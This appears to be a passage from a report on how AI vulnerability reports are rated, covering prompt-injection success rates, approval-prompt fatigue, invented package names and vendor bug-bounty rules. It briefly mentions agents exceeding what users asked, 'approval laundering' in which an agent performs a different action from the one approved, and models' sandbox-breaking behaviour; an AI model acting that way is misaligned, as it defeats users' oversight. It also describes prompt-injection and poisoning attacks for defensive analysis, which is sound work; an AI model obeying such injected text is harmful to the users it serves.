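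How the chatbot promoted the books made a large difference. When it merely listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, the share was 26.8%, not significantly higher than with the search page. When it had instructions to persuade people without their noticing, the share was 40.7%, and only 14.6% of participants reported any bias. A poisoned memory may likewise have little effect if it only makes an assistant reorder its suggestions slightly, but it could change many decisions if it makes the assistant argue for the planted company.

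In another version, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled the promoted books "Sponsored". The share fell only to 55.5%, and the drop was not statistically significant. Choosing a free e-book is a low-stakes decision, though, and people may be more careful with a large contract.

None of these experiments shows how many people would phone a scammer after reading a false summary. The true figure could well be lower than the experimental ones, because a phone call takes more effort than choosing a book and gives the caller time to become suspicious. But 2% is only an illustration, and there is no evidence that it is typical.

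### Who installs invented packages

Researchers have good data on how often models invent packages and much weaker data on how often anyone installs them. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so an attacker who registers one of these could reach customers of several AI companies at once. The models had no access to the registries, and an assistant that can look up a name before suggesting it might do better.

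Attackers have mostly not exploited these invented package names yet. Churilov checked 2,282 of them in November 2026, about six months after the models produced them, and found that 25 had since been registered. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov also found that the models still suggested 23 names whose malicious packages the registries had already removed.

The best-known evidence on installation comes from researcher Bar Lanyado, who published a harmless package called "huggingface-cli" after seeing models repeatedly recommend that name. Willison (2024) reports 30,000 downloads in three months, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 and cautions that AI-generated commands may not have caused them. People could also easily make this mistake themselves, because developers install the real huggingface-cli tool with a different command.

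In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen reports a similar test by Aikido, which sells software security tools. In October 2025 someone published a batch of AI-written instruction files for coding agents, and two of the files included a command to run a nonexistent package called "react-codeshift". Other developers copied the files, and by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 repositories. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package, and it was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, then between one and four times a day.

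Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads to automated scanners, which fetch every new package, and the later ones to agents following the instructions. This suggests download counts can greatly exaggerate the number of real installations. Neither test gives a value for the last factor, because nobody knows how many people or agents saw the command and did not run it.

*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers often "trust but verify", treating AI-generated code as a draft to check and edit. But this habit may not protect them from a malicious package, which can run its own code during installation, before the developer has reviewed that code.

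Agents seem to do less checking than people. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, ran 1,920 trials in which an assistant had to install one of six real research programs. Most copies came with evidence of their origin, such as a digital signature, and some signatures were from the wrong party. The assistants opened such evidence before installing in only 9 trials (0.5%) and never verified it. Adding a step that asked for approval before each command made no real difference.

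Shan's trials used real software, so they don't show how often an agent would install an invented package. They do suggest that an agent given an install command won't make the check that a careful developer might make. For an agent that installs packages without asking, a rater could reasonably set the last factor close to 1.

### Approval prompts

Many agents ask a person for approval before doing anything risky, and vendors often present this as the main safeguard. Its value depends on how often people refuse dangerous requests.

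Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. It described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

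Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check.

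Hossain and colleagues found a lower but still high rate. They asked 80 volunteers to each decide whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, half of which were unsafe. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps reduced it to 32.5%. The rate was lowest, at 24.2%, when the interface presented the same information as the log but stated the overall consequence in a sentence, for example that an attachment contained raw invoice rows.

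The last improvement may be due to chance, but the overall reduction from 55.0% to 24.2% is large. However, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and participants approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

The two experiments probably had different results because Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, while half of the requests in the other study were unsafe, which gave its participants good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's setup is closer to ordinary use. The table applies both sets of results to the 5,000 bad outputs in the illustrative example, assuming that each output leads an agent to propose a harmful action.

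| How the agent gets permission | Share of harmful actions that go ahead | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't ask | 100% | 5,000 |
| Command prompt, tested by Anthropic | 86.4% | about 4,320 |
| Conventional prompt, tested by Hossain and colleagues | 55.0% | 2,750 |
| Prompt that states the consequence, from the same study | 24.2% | 1,210 |

An approval prompt can therefore prevent most of the harm or very little, depending on its design and how many prompts the user has already seen. All three prompts would have the same User Interaction value in CVSS 3.1.

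Letting users set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

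The share of excessive actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower among the people with rules. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, users had personally approved 133. At four rules per person, the group would have had 35 people and 245 excessive actions, so about 60% went ahead. The study had no attacker, but a user would face the same choice if a prompt injection had caused the action.

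Many users turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an AI agent's actions, so a rating that assumes a person will review each action doesn't apply to them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

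Prompts can also misrepresent what the agent is about to do. Hossain and colleagues cite research by Wang (2026) on "approval laundering", in which the user approves one action and the agent carries out another. Reading the prompt carefully doesn't protect the user from this. The design by Hossain and colleagues takes the prompt's details from a separate record of the agent's actions, rather than from the agent's description, and checks them again if anything changes after the user approves.

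### Whether the user's decision ends the vendor's responsibility

Anthropic told LayerX that the user had chosen to install the tools and let them run without prompts. This position has a reasonable argument behind it. Only the user knows whether they want to delete a file or send a report, and an agent that refused every risky action would be useless. A person can also misuse any piece of information. Few people would say that an email program has a vulnerability because a user believed a scammer's message, and vendors can argue that the same is true of an AI summary.

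Vendors' descriptions are less clear about who is at fault. Google explains that an attacker may share malicious content with a user, who "unintentionally references" it in a prompt. This makes the user an unintentional part of the cause. Microsoft advises people to inspect links to AI assistants before clicking and to review what their assistant remembers. On the same page, it acknowledges that users often accept AI recommendations at face value and wouldn't know how to check for a poisoned memory or fix it. It's hard to see how these users can be the main defence.

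The comparison with email also has a weakness. In an ordinary scam, the email program displays a message that the scammer wrote. In the Gemini attack, Google's product writes the warning and shows it where users expect a summary, while the instruction that caused it is invisible. A user who believes the warning is relying on the product in the way Google intended.

Approval prompts raise a similar objection, because the vendor decides what a prompt shows and how often it appears, and both affect the result. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* argues that approval fatigue keeps many approvals from being meaningful reviews. Anthropic has largely accepted this point for Claude Code. Its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to testers, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making the check the default in place of the prompts. It still recommends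 that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But when the software approves an action, the vendor can no longer say that the user decided to allow it.

Users do sometimes exercise judgement. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. People seem to pay attention when they are asked about something they understand and care about. Someone who deliberately switches off all the checks bears more responsibility than someone who approves a misleading request.

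A sensible compromise would be to lower a severity rating only as much as the user's decision reduces the harm. A vendor that wants a lower rating because of its approval prompt could publish the share of dangerous requests that users refuse when prompted. In Anthropic's experiment, that share was 13.6%, which would justify only a small reduction.

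## Failures that do not happen every time

An approval prompt matters only after an attack has led the agent to propose something harmful. With a language model, that may happen in one attempt out of two or one in a thousand. This attack success rate is the middle factor in the estimate of victims, and it also affects whether a vendor can confirm a report. If the vendor's triager, the employee who checks incoming reports, tries the attack a few times and nothing happens, the triager can't tell whether the researcher was wrong or the attempts were unlucky.

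### Why an attack may not repeat

The most obvious reason is random sampling. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a malicious email has a 5% chance of getting the model to comply, it will look harmless 19 times out of 20.

Developers can turn this randomness off by setting a value called temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token, but the answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an AI company's article from September 2025, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992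 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The answers varied because of other people's traffic. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference determines which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test.

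*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips also change the answers. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. The Feynman experiment didn't involve an attack, so it doesn't show how often rounding affects whether an attack succeeds.

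The product may also have changed since the researcher tested it. Vendors update models and default settings, and even professional testers can miss this. Gray Swan, a security company that tests Anthropic's models, ran attacks on several of them with "thinking" (reasoning before the answer) supposedly off, but a new default had turned it on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on tests of the model, corrects the error. The setting can matter a lot. When Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded on 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without.

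Separate safety filters are another source of variation. When a filter blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In one set of coding tests, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The next version, Fable 5.2, blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Some attacks on the earlier version may stop working only because fewer requests reach the older model.

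Users can normally see when this switch happens, but a vendor can also intervene invisibly. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, describes safeguards that Anthropic announced for Fable 5 in June 2026. In a narrow set of cases related to AI development, they would have altered requests without telling the user. After strong criticism, Anthropic withdrew them within 48 hours. With safeguards like these, a researcher couldn't be sure which prompt the model had received.

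A triager may be unable to reproduce a failure because their account differs from the victim's. An assistant may remember earlier conversations, search a full mailbox or read a web page that has since changed. EchoLeak worked only if Copilot retrieved the attacker's email, so a triager who used a nearly empty test mailbox and asked a different question might have seen nothing. Researchers can reduce this problem by saving the pages and conversation history along with the prompt.

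### What a few failed attempts prove

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works 5% of the time, a triager who tries it five times has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of never seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
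|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63.4% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Five failed attempts in a row prove very little, because an attack that works on 45% of attempts would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, a triager needs 59 attempts if it works 5% of the time and 299 if it works 1% of the time.

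The formula covers only the randomness between attempts. If the attack fails because the triager has the wrong model version or an empty mailbox, it may fail 1,000 times in a row and still work on the victim.

Measuring how often an attack works takes more work than seeing it succeed once. Suppose a triager wants to know whether an attack works 50% or 30% of the time, runs it ten times, and accepts it if it succeeds at least five times. An attack with a true rate of 50% will fail this test 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% will pass it 15% of the time.

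Adding trials without changing the pass mark reduces only one of the two kinds of error. With 100 trials and a pass mark of 50 successes, an attack that works 30% of the time almost never passes, but one that works 50% of the time still fails the test nearly half the time because its true rate is right at the pass mark. Separating the two rates requires a pass mark between them. With 70 trials and a pass mark of 28 successes (40%), each kind of error happens less than 5% of the time. Seventy trials take little effort if a script can run them and check the results, but they could take days if someone has to reset a mailbox and read each answer.

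### OpenAI's 50% rule

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty program for safety problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. One category covers text from an attacker that hijacks another person's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private data. To qualify, the behaviour must be reproducible "at least 50% of the time". The announcement doesn't specify the number of trials.

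The rule makes triage much easier. An attack that works half the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, so a triager can quickly dismiss most reports based on a lucky screenshot. The rule also encourages researchers to improve an attack before submitting it, which gives OpenAI a clearer example to study. Reliability also affects the reward. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports payments of up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with suggested remedies.

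However, the rule is a poor guide to harm. An attack that works 50% of the time and reaches 1,000 people produces 500 bad outputs. One that works 5% of the time and reaches 100,000 people produces 5,000, but doesn't qualify under the rule. Sending an email to more people takes an attacker very little extra effort, so a spammer has less reason than a bounty hunter to care about reliability. Anthropic similarly notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular target.

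OpenAI's tests suggest that many attacks would not qualify. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and similar content succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, and slightly less often against the other two versions. That average could include a few attacks that work nearly every time, and those would qualify. TechRepublic also warns that these percentages aren't the probability of a real breach.

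Whether an attack reaches 50% also depends partly on the researcher's skill and patience. Someone who finds an attack that works 20% of the time may get it to 60% by rewording it. Aim Labs, for example, redesigned its email to match more questions. Rewording the attack doesn't change the weakness in the product. OpenAI's rule is reasonable for deciding which reports its staff should spend time on, but a vendor shouldn't treat an attack that works 40% of the time as less severe just because it doesn't qualify.

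### Success rates at one attempt and at many

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 includes results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks that people submitted to public competitions and that tended to work on several models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
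| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Google has since improved. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives newer Gray Swan figures for 15 attacks, ranging from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model.

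Results for one model also vary with the task, so a single success rate can't describe them all. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts.

The repeated-trials formula tends to overestimate these benchmark results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The actual rates are lower probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeed 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and never succeed in the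 other half, the average success rate is 5% for one attempt but only about 50% for 100. A rater who starts from an average rate will therefore overestimate the risk from repeated attempts in the hard scenarios and underestimate it in the easy ones.

The choice of attacks matters at least as much as the number of attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gave Opus 5's rate in July as 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate was 4.8%.

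The effect is much larger with Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, which learns from earlier attacks and then makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. In 2026 Gray Swan made a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. "Probes" are filters that check incoming content for planted instructions. Both models had thinking turned on.

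| Model and attacker | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, earlier Shade | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
| Opus 5, stronger Shade | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1, earlier Shade | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1, stronger Shade | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but, without probes, much less safe against the stronger one. Anthropic considers the stronger test unrealistic, because Shade practised on the same scenarios and real attackers can't usually make 200 attempts unnoticed. These are fair reasons not to treat the stronger test's 90.93% as a forecast. The earlier test's 2.68% isn't a forecast either, and a severity rating based on it could become badly outdated when someone develops a better attack.

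An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They submitted 67,634 of these attempts for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was about 3% of all attempts but 13% of submissions, because participants could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit. Bug reports go through the same kind of selection, usually without any record of the failed attempts.

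Successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants hadn't begun to run out of attacks that worked. Unlike real attackers, they could read the whole conversation before writing their instructions, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for this kind of attack, which gets only one turn to work.

### Asking for more than one failure

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty that took another approach to unreliable failures. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each report had to show that the model violated its own documentation, which listed its intended uses and test results. A panel judged whether the problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the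 documentation. Participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

Many hackers began as they would with ordinary software, by submitting one prompt that produced a harmful answer. The panel usually rejected these reports because a single bad answer may fall within a failure rate the developer already knows about. It wanted evidence of a systematic problem, such as a type of prompt that repeatedly got past OLMo's safety filter.

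This frustrated participants, so on the first day the panel introduced a $50 reward for interesting single failures and kept $500 for systematic ones. People could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, and again when these payments ended, but he learned to collect broader evidence and eventually earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues recommend keeping some reward for single examples, with limits, because the engineer would probably have given up without the early payments.

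The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, which stopped participants from showing only the failures. A person who tries 1,000 prompts on a model that fails 1% of the time will get about ten bad answers, and a report containing only those ten would make the model seem to fail every time. Even with the logs, spot checks found reports whose claims didn't match their own data. McGregor and colleagues say the most useful addition would have been a way for participants to label each answer, for example as safe or unsafe, so that the panel could count the results.

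The panel also found that the organisers had set up the safety filter incorrectly. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal, which made jailbreaks easier. The participants couldn't see this setting. Some of the reports therefore described a fault in the event's configuration more than in the model, and someone with a different setup might not have been able to reproduce the failures.

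Comparing a failure rate with the vendor's documentation can catch rare failures that OpenAI's fixed threshold would miss. Suppose a vendor states that a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, and a tester finds five misses in 100 fairly chosen requests. If the vendor is right, the chance of finding five or more misses is only about 0.3%, yet a 5% failure rate is far too low for OpenAI's rule. But this approach depends on the vendor making a specific claim. OLMo's documentation was deliberately ambitious to give participants something to disprove, whereas a cautious company could avoid reports by promising very little.

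It also takes a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and the panel gave participants individual help in person. A vendor that receives thousands of reports online would need to automate much of this work.

### Whether Attack Complexity can represent probability

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works, so a rater might use Attack Complexity instead. This has some basis in version 3.1, since a random draw inside a model is a condition outside the attacker's control. Raising Attack Complexity from Low to High would lower the worked example's score from 7.5 to 5.9.

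The metric is a bad substitute, though. It has only two values, so a rater would have to choose a cut-off, and attacks that work 40% and 0.1% of the time could easily get the same score. A High rating also usually implies that the attacker must prepare for each target, for instance by learning how its network is set up. Someone who sends 1,000 people an attack that works 5% of the time needs no such preparation and can expect about 50 successes. For the attacker, that is close to the "repeatable success" that defines a Low rating.

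The better choice depends on whether the attacker can keep trying. Low seems right for an injection in a mass email, even if it rarely works. High is easier to justify if the attacker has one chance against one person, or if failed attempts are likely to raise an alarm. A rater could explain the choice by publishing the success rate and a realistic number of attempts beside the vector string.

The Attack Requirements metric in CVSS 4.0 is a closer match, because its race-condition example covers attacks that need several attempts, but it too has only two values. OWASP's AIVSS, which extends CVSS to agents, has a separate factor for non-determinism.

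### What "fixed" means when a patch lowers a rate

Vendors can't expect to eliminate prompt injection by retraining a model. Schneier thinks it is impossible to prevent in general, though he notes that vendors are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

A lower success rate helps more against some attackers than others. Suppose a patch reduces an attack's success rate from 50% to 5%. If a spammer sends one email to each of 1,000 people, the expected number of successes falls from 500 to 50. If a spy can make 100 independent attempts against one executive, the chance of at least one success falls only from almost 100% to 99.4%. Similarly, in the Shade results, probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still broke 36 of the 40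 scenarios, compared with 38 before.

A success-rate threshold can make a small improvement look like a complete fix. If a vendor reduces an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, the attack no longer meets OpenAI's standard, but we should still expect two-thirds as many victims as before.

A test with no successful attacks can only put an upper limit on the success rate. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards in 110 browser scenarios, made ten attempts in each, and recorded no successful attacks. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.27% (at 95% confidence). Attempts in the same scenario probably aren't independent, and counting each scenario once raises the upper limit to about 2.7%. Anthropic also developed these attacks against an older model, so attacks designed for Fable 5.1 might work better.

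Some fixes work regardless of how the model behaves. If a chat window never loads images from outside addresses, an attacker can't use such an image to leak data, however often the model follows the attacker's instructions. A vendor can reasonably call that route closed, because anyone can test the rule and expect the same result each time. When a patch only makes the model less likely to follow the attacker's instructions, the vendor should publish the attacks' success rate before and after the patch, along with the number of trials and the attacks tested.

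## How company bug bars and bounty programs rate AI reports

Before patching an AI failure, a vendor has to decide whether the report describes a vulnerability, and many vendors tell researchers little about how they decide. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI problems. Of the nine companies that most actively encouraged AI reports, only four, including Microsoft, had published a severity scheme for them.

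### Microsoft's AI bug bar

Microsoft divides AI vulnerabilities into three groups: attacks that manipulate a model's answer to a single request, attacks that corrupt a model during training, and attacks that extract information by questioning a model.

The first group contains prompt injection and input perturbation, which means altering a valid input so that the model gets it wrong, such as changing a picture so that an image classifier mislabels it. Microsoft rates both in the same way:

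- **Critical** if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any user interaction.
- **Important** if the attacker can do the same things but needs some interaction, such as "one or more clicks".
- **Content-related issue** if the attacker can only influence what the model writes. This label replaces a severity level, and Microsoft assesses such reports separately under its principles for responsible AI.

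In Microsoft's AI bug bar, a single click therefore lowers the rating by one level. In its sample bug bar for ordinary software, clicking an emailed link doesn't lower the rating. The AI version also doesn't distinguish one click from several, or opening a link from dismissing a warning.

Microsoft doesn't always follow these levels. The one-click SearchLeak attack on Copilot should have been Important, but SoylentNews reports that Microsoft rated it Critical. Microsoft says it also considers how easy an attack is, which may explain the higher rating.

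The amount of data at risk doesn't affect the rating either. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains that the CoSnitch attack could at first expose only what the victim had told Copilot in chats. If the victim had connected Copilot to Gmail, Drive and a calendar, the attacker could collect passwords from emails and everything in the Drive folder. Both cases would be rated Important because they involve another user's data and one click.

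The second group covers poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data, code or design. Microsoft rates this Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other people or generates content shown directly to them, and Low if it affects only the attacker. A poisoned model that shows people false statements is therefore Critical, while a prompt injection that does the same has no severity level. Poisoning affects everyone who uses the model, while an injection affects one request at a time, which is one argument for the difference. That argument is weaker when an attacker can email the same injection to a million people.

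### Attacks that extract information

For the third group, the rating depends on how sensitive the exposed information is. Microsoft uses the same data classes here as it does for its online services.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
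| Property inference | A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference | Missing details of a partly known record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | Individual training records | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Input extraction | What another user typed | Important | Low | Low |
| Model stealing | The model's design or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
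| Prompt extraction | The system prompt | Not in scope | Not in scope | Not in scope |

Microsoft counts these attacks only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy", but it gives no figure. Some minimum is necessary. If half the people on a list were in a training set, anyone could guess whether a particular person was in it and be right half the time, so an attack that is right 51% of the time reveals almost nothing.

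However, an average can hide serious exposures. Suppose an attack identifies 10% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its overall accuracy of 55% would sound harmless, but it would expose one person in ten. A triager should therefore consider how confident the attacker can be about the most exposed people as well as the average.

Model stealing is the only attack in this group that can be rated Critical. Reconstructing confidential training records, which could describe real people, can be rated no higher than Important. Piao and colleagues found that companies consistently accept reports of model extraction, and suggest this is because the vendor's own intellectual property is at risk. Another argument for the high rating is that an attacker with a copy of a model can develop attacks on it offline, without the vendor noticing.

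A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Microsoft excludes system prompt extraction, however sensitive the contents are. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for others, has a sample severity table for AI products that rates revealing hidden system prompts as High, with a $5,000 bounty. According to TecnetOne, a security company, OWASP doesn't consider exposure a vulnerability in itself, but sees a risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or enforces security rules. OWASP's approach is the most sensible of the three. Microsoft's rule, read literally, would exclude even the extraction of a prompt that contains a password.

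HackerOne's sample rates an attack Critical if someone can alter the documents an assistant searches so that every user sees "malicious or misleading content". But Microsoft would call this a content-related issue if the attacker did it through prompt injection and achieved nothing more.

### How the bug bar has changed

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement on machine learning to Microsoft's general bug bar. It listed nine threats but gave none of them a severity level. In one, an attacker shines coloured light on a stop sign so that a self-driving car no longer recognises it. In another, trolls get an AI moderator to ban certain words, which locks out legitimate users whose names match. The supplement covered only deliberate attacks and didn't mention prompt injection.

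Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* added severity levels in August 2023. It introduced the three groups Microsoft still uses, but called prompt injection "command injection" to make clear that getting text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does. Adding irrelevant information wouldn't count, but making the model perform a completely different task would. The term also covered instructions hidden in images.

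Microsoft has since changed several of the rules it announced in 2023.

| | August 2023 announcement | Current bug bar |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an injection severe | Other users see the manipulated response, or it affects decisions about them | The attacker takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges |
| User interaction | Not mentioned | Lowers Critical to Important |
| Manipulated text shown to another user | Higher severity | Content-related issue |
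| Poisoning that affects only the attacker | Out of scope | Low |
| Extracting a system prompt | Severity depends on how sensitive the prompt is | Not in scope |

The most important change is to how the rules treat manipulated text. Under the 2023 rules, an attack on Copilot like the fake password warning in Gemini's email summaries would have been a strong candidate for a high rating, because the model would have shown a manipulated response to someone other than the attacker. Under the current rules, the same attack has no severity level unless the attacker also takes data or performs a privileged action.

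The current wording is easier to apply. A triager can check whether data reached the attacker's server, but would struggle to say how misleading a summary must be to count as manipulated. The drawback is that Microsoft no longer uses severity levels for attacks that cause harm through what the victim believes.

### What Microsoft pays for

The bug bar also affects what researchers earn. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, pays for Critical, Important and Moderate vulnerabilities. A complete report of "inference manipulation", the group that includes prompt injection, earns $8,000 if Critical, $4,000 if Important and $1,000 if Moderate. The bug bar has no Moderate row for this group, so it's unclear what would earn the $1,000. An incomplete report earns a tenth as much. A Critical code injection earns up to $30,000, nearly four times as much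 as a Critical prompt injection. If a report fits several categories, Microsoft pays the highest single award, so a prompt injection that leaks data might earn $12,000 as information disclosure.

Among 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, Piao and colleagues found that only four paid less for AI problems than for most other vulnerabilities of comparable severity. Twenty used the same rates for both, and nine paid more for AI problems.

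Microsoft lists several kinds of AI report that typically earn nothing:

- Prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker.
- Hallucinations in which the model only pretends to run code.
- Leaks of the system prompt.
- Content-related issues, which researchers can still report under the heading "AI derived harm".
- Vulnerabilities that require "extensive or unlikely user actions".

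Microsoft may also refuse to pay for types of vulnerability for which it is already "investigating broad mitigations". That could cover many prompt injection reports, since vendors are looking for a general defence against it.

The rules also vary between Microsoft's programs. In February and March 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty for the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, open only to participants in a hacking event. It also excluded injections that affect only the attacker, but it paid nothing for Moderate vulnerabilities. According to the consumer program's revision history, Microsoft removed poisoning from the award table in September 2025 "to align with" the AI bug bar, yet the bug bar still rated poisoning in June 2026.

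### Google's rules

Google (2023) began with a table of AI reports it would and wouldn't accept. The table excluded cases where an AI product helps someone do harm they could already do with other tools, for example by answering a dangerous question whose answer is already online.

A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for also excluding jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. It's difficult to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, so Google can't easily apply its rule of paying only the first person to report a problem. And a model may have an infinite number of them. Google received more than 140 AI reports that year, and about one in six led a product team to make changes, similar to the rate for its bounties in general.

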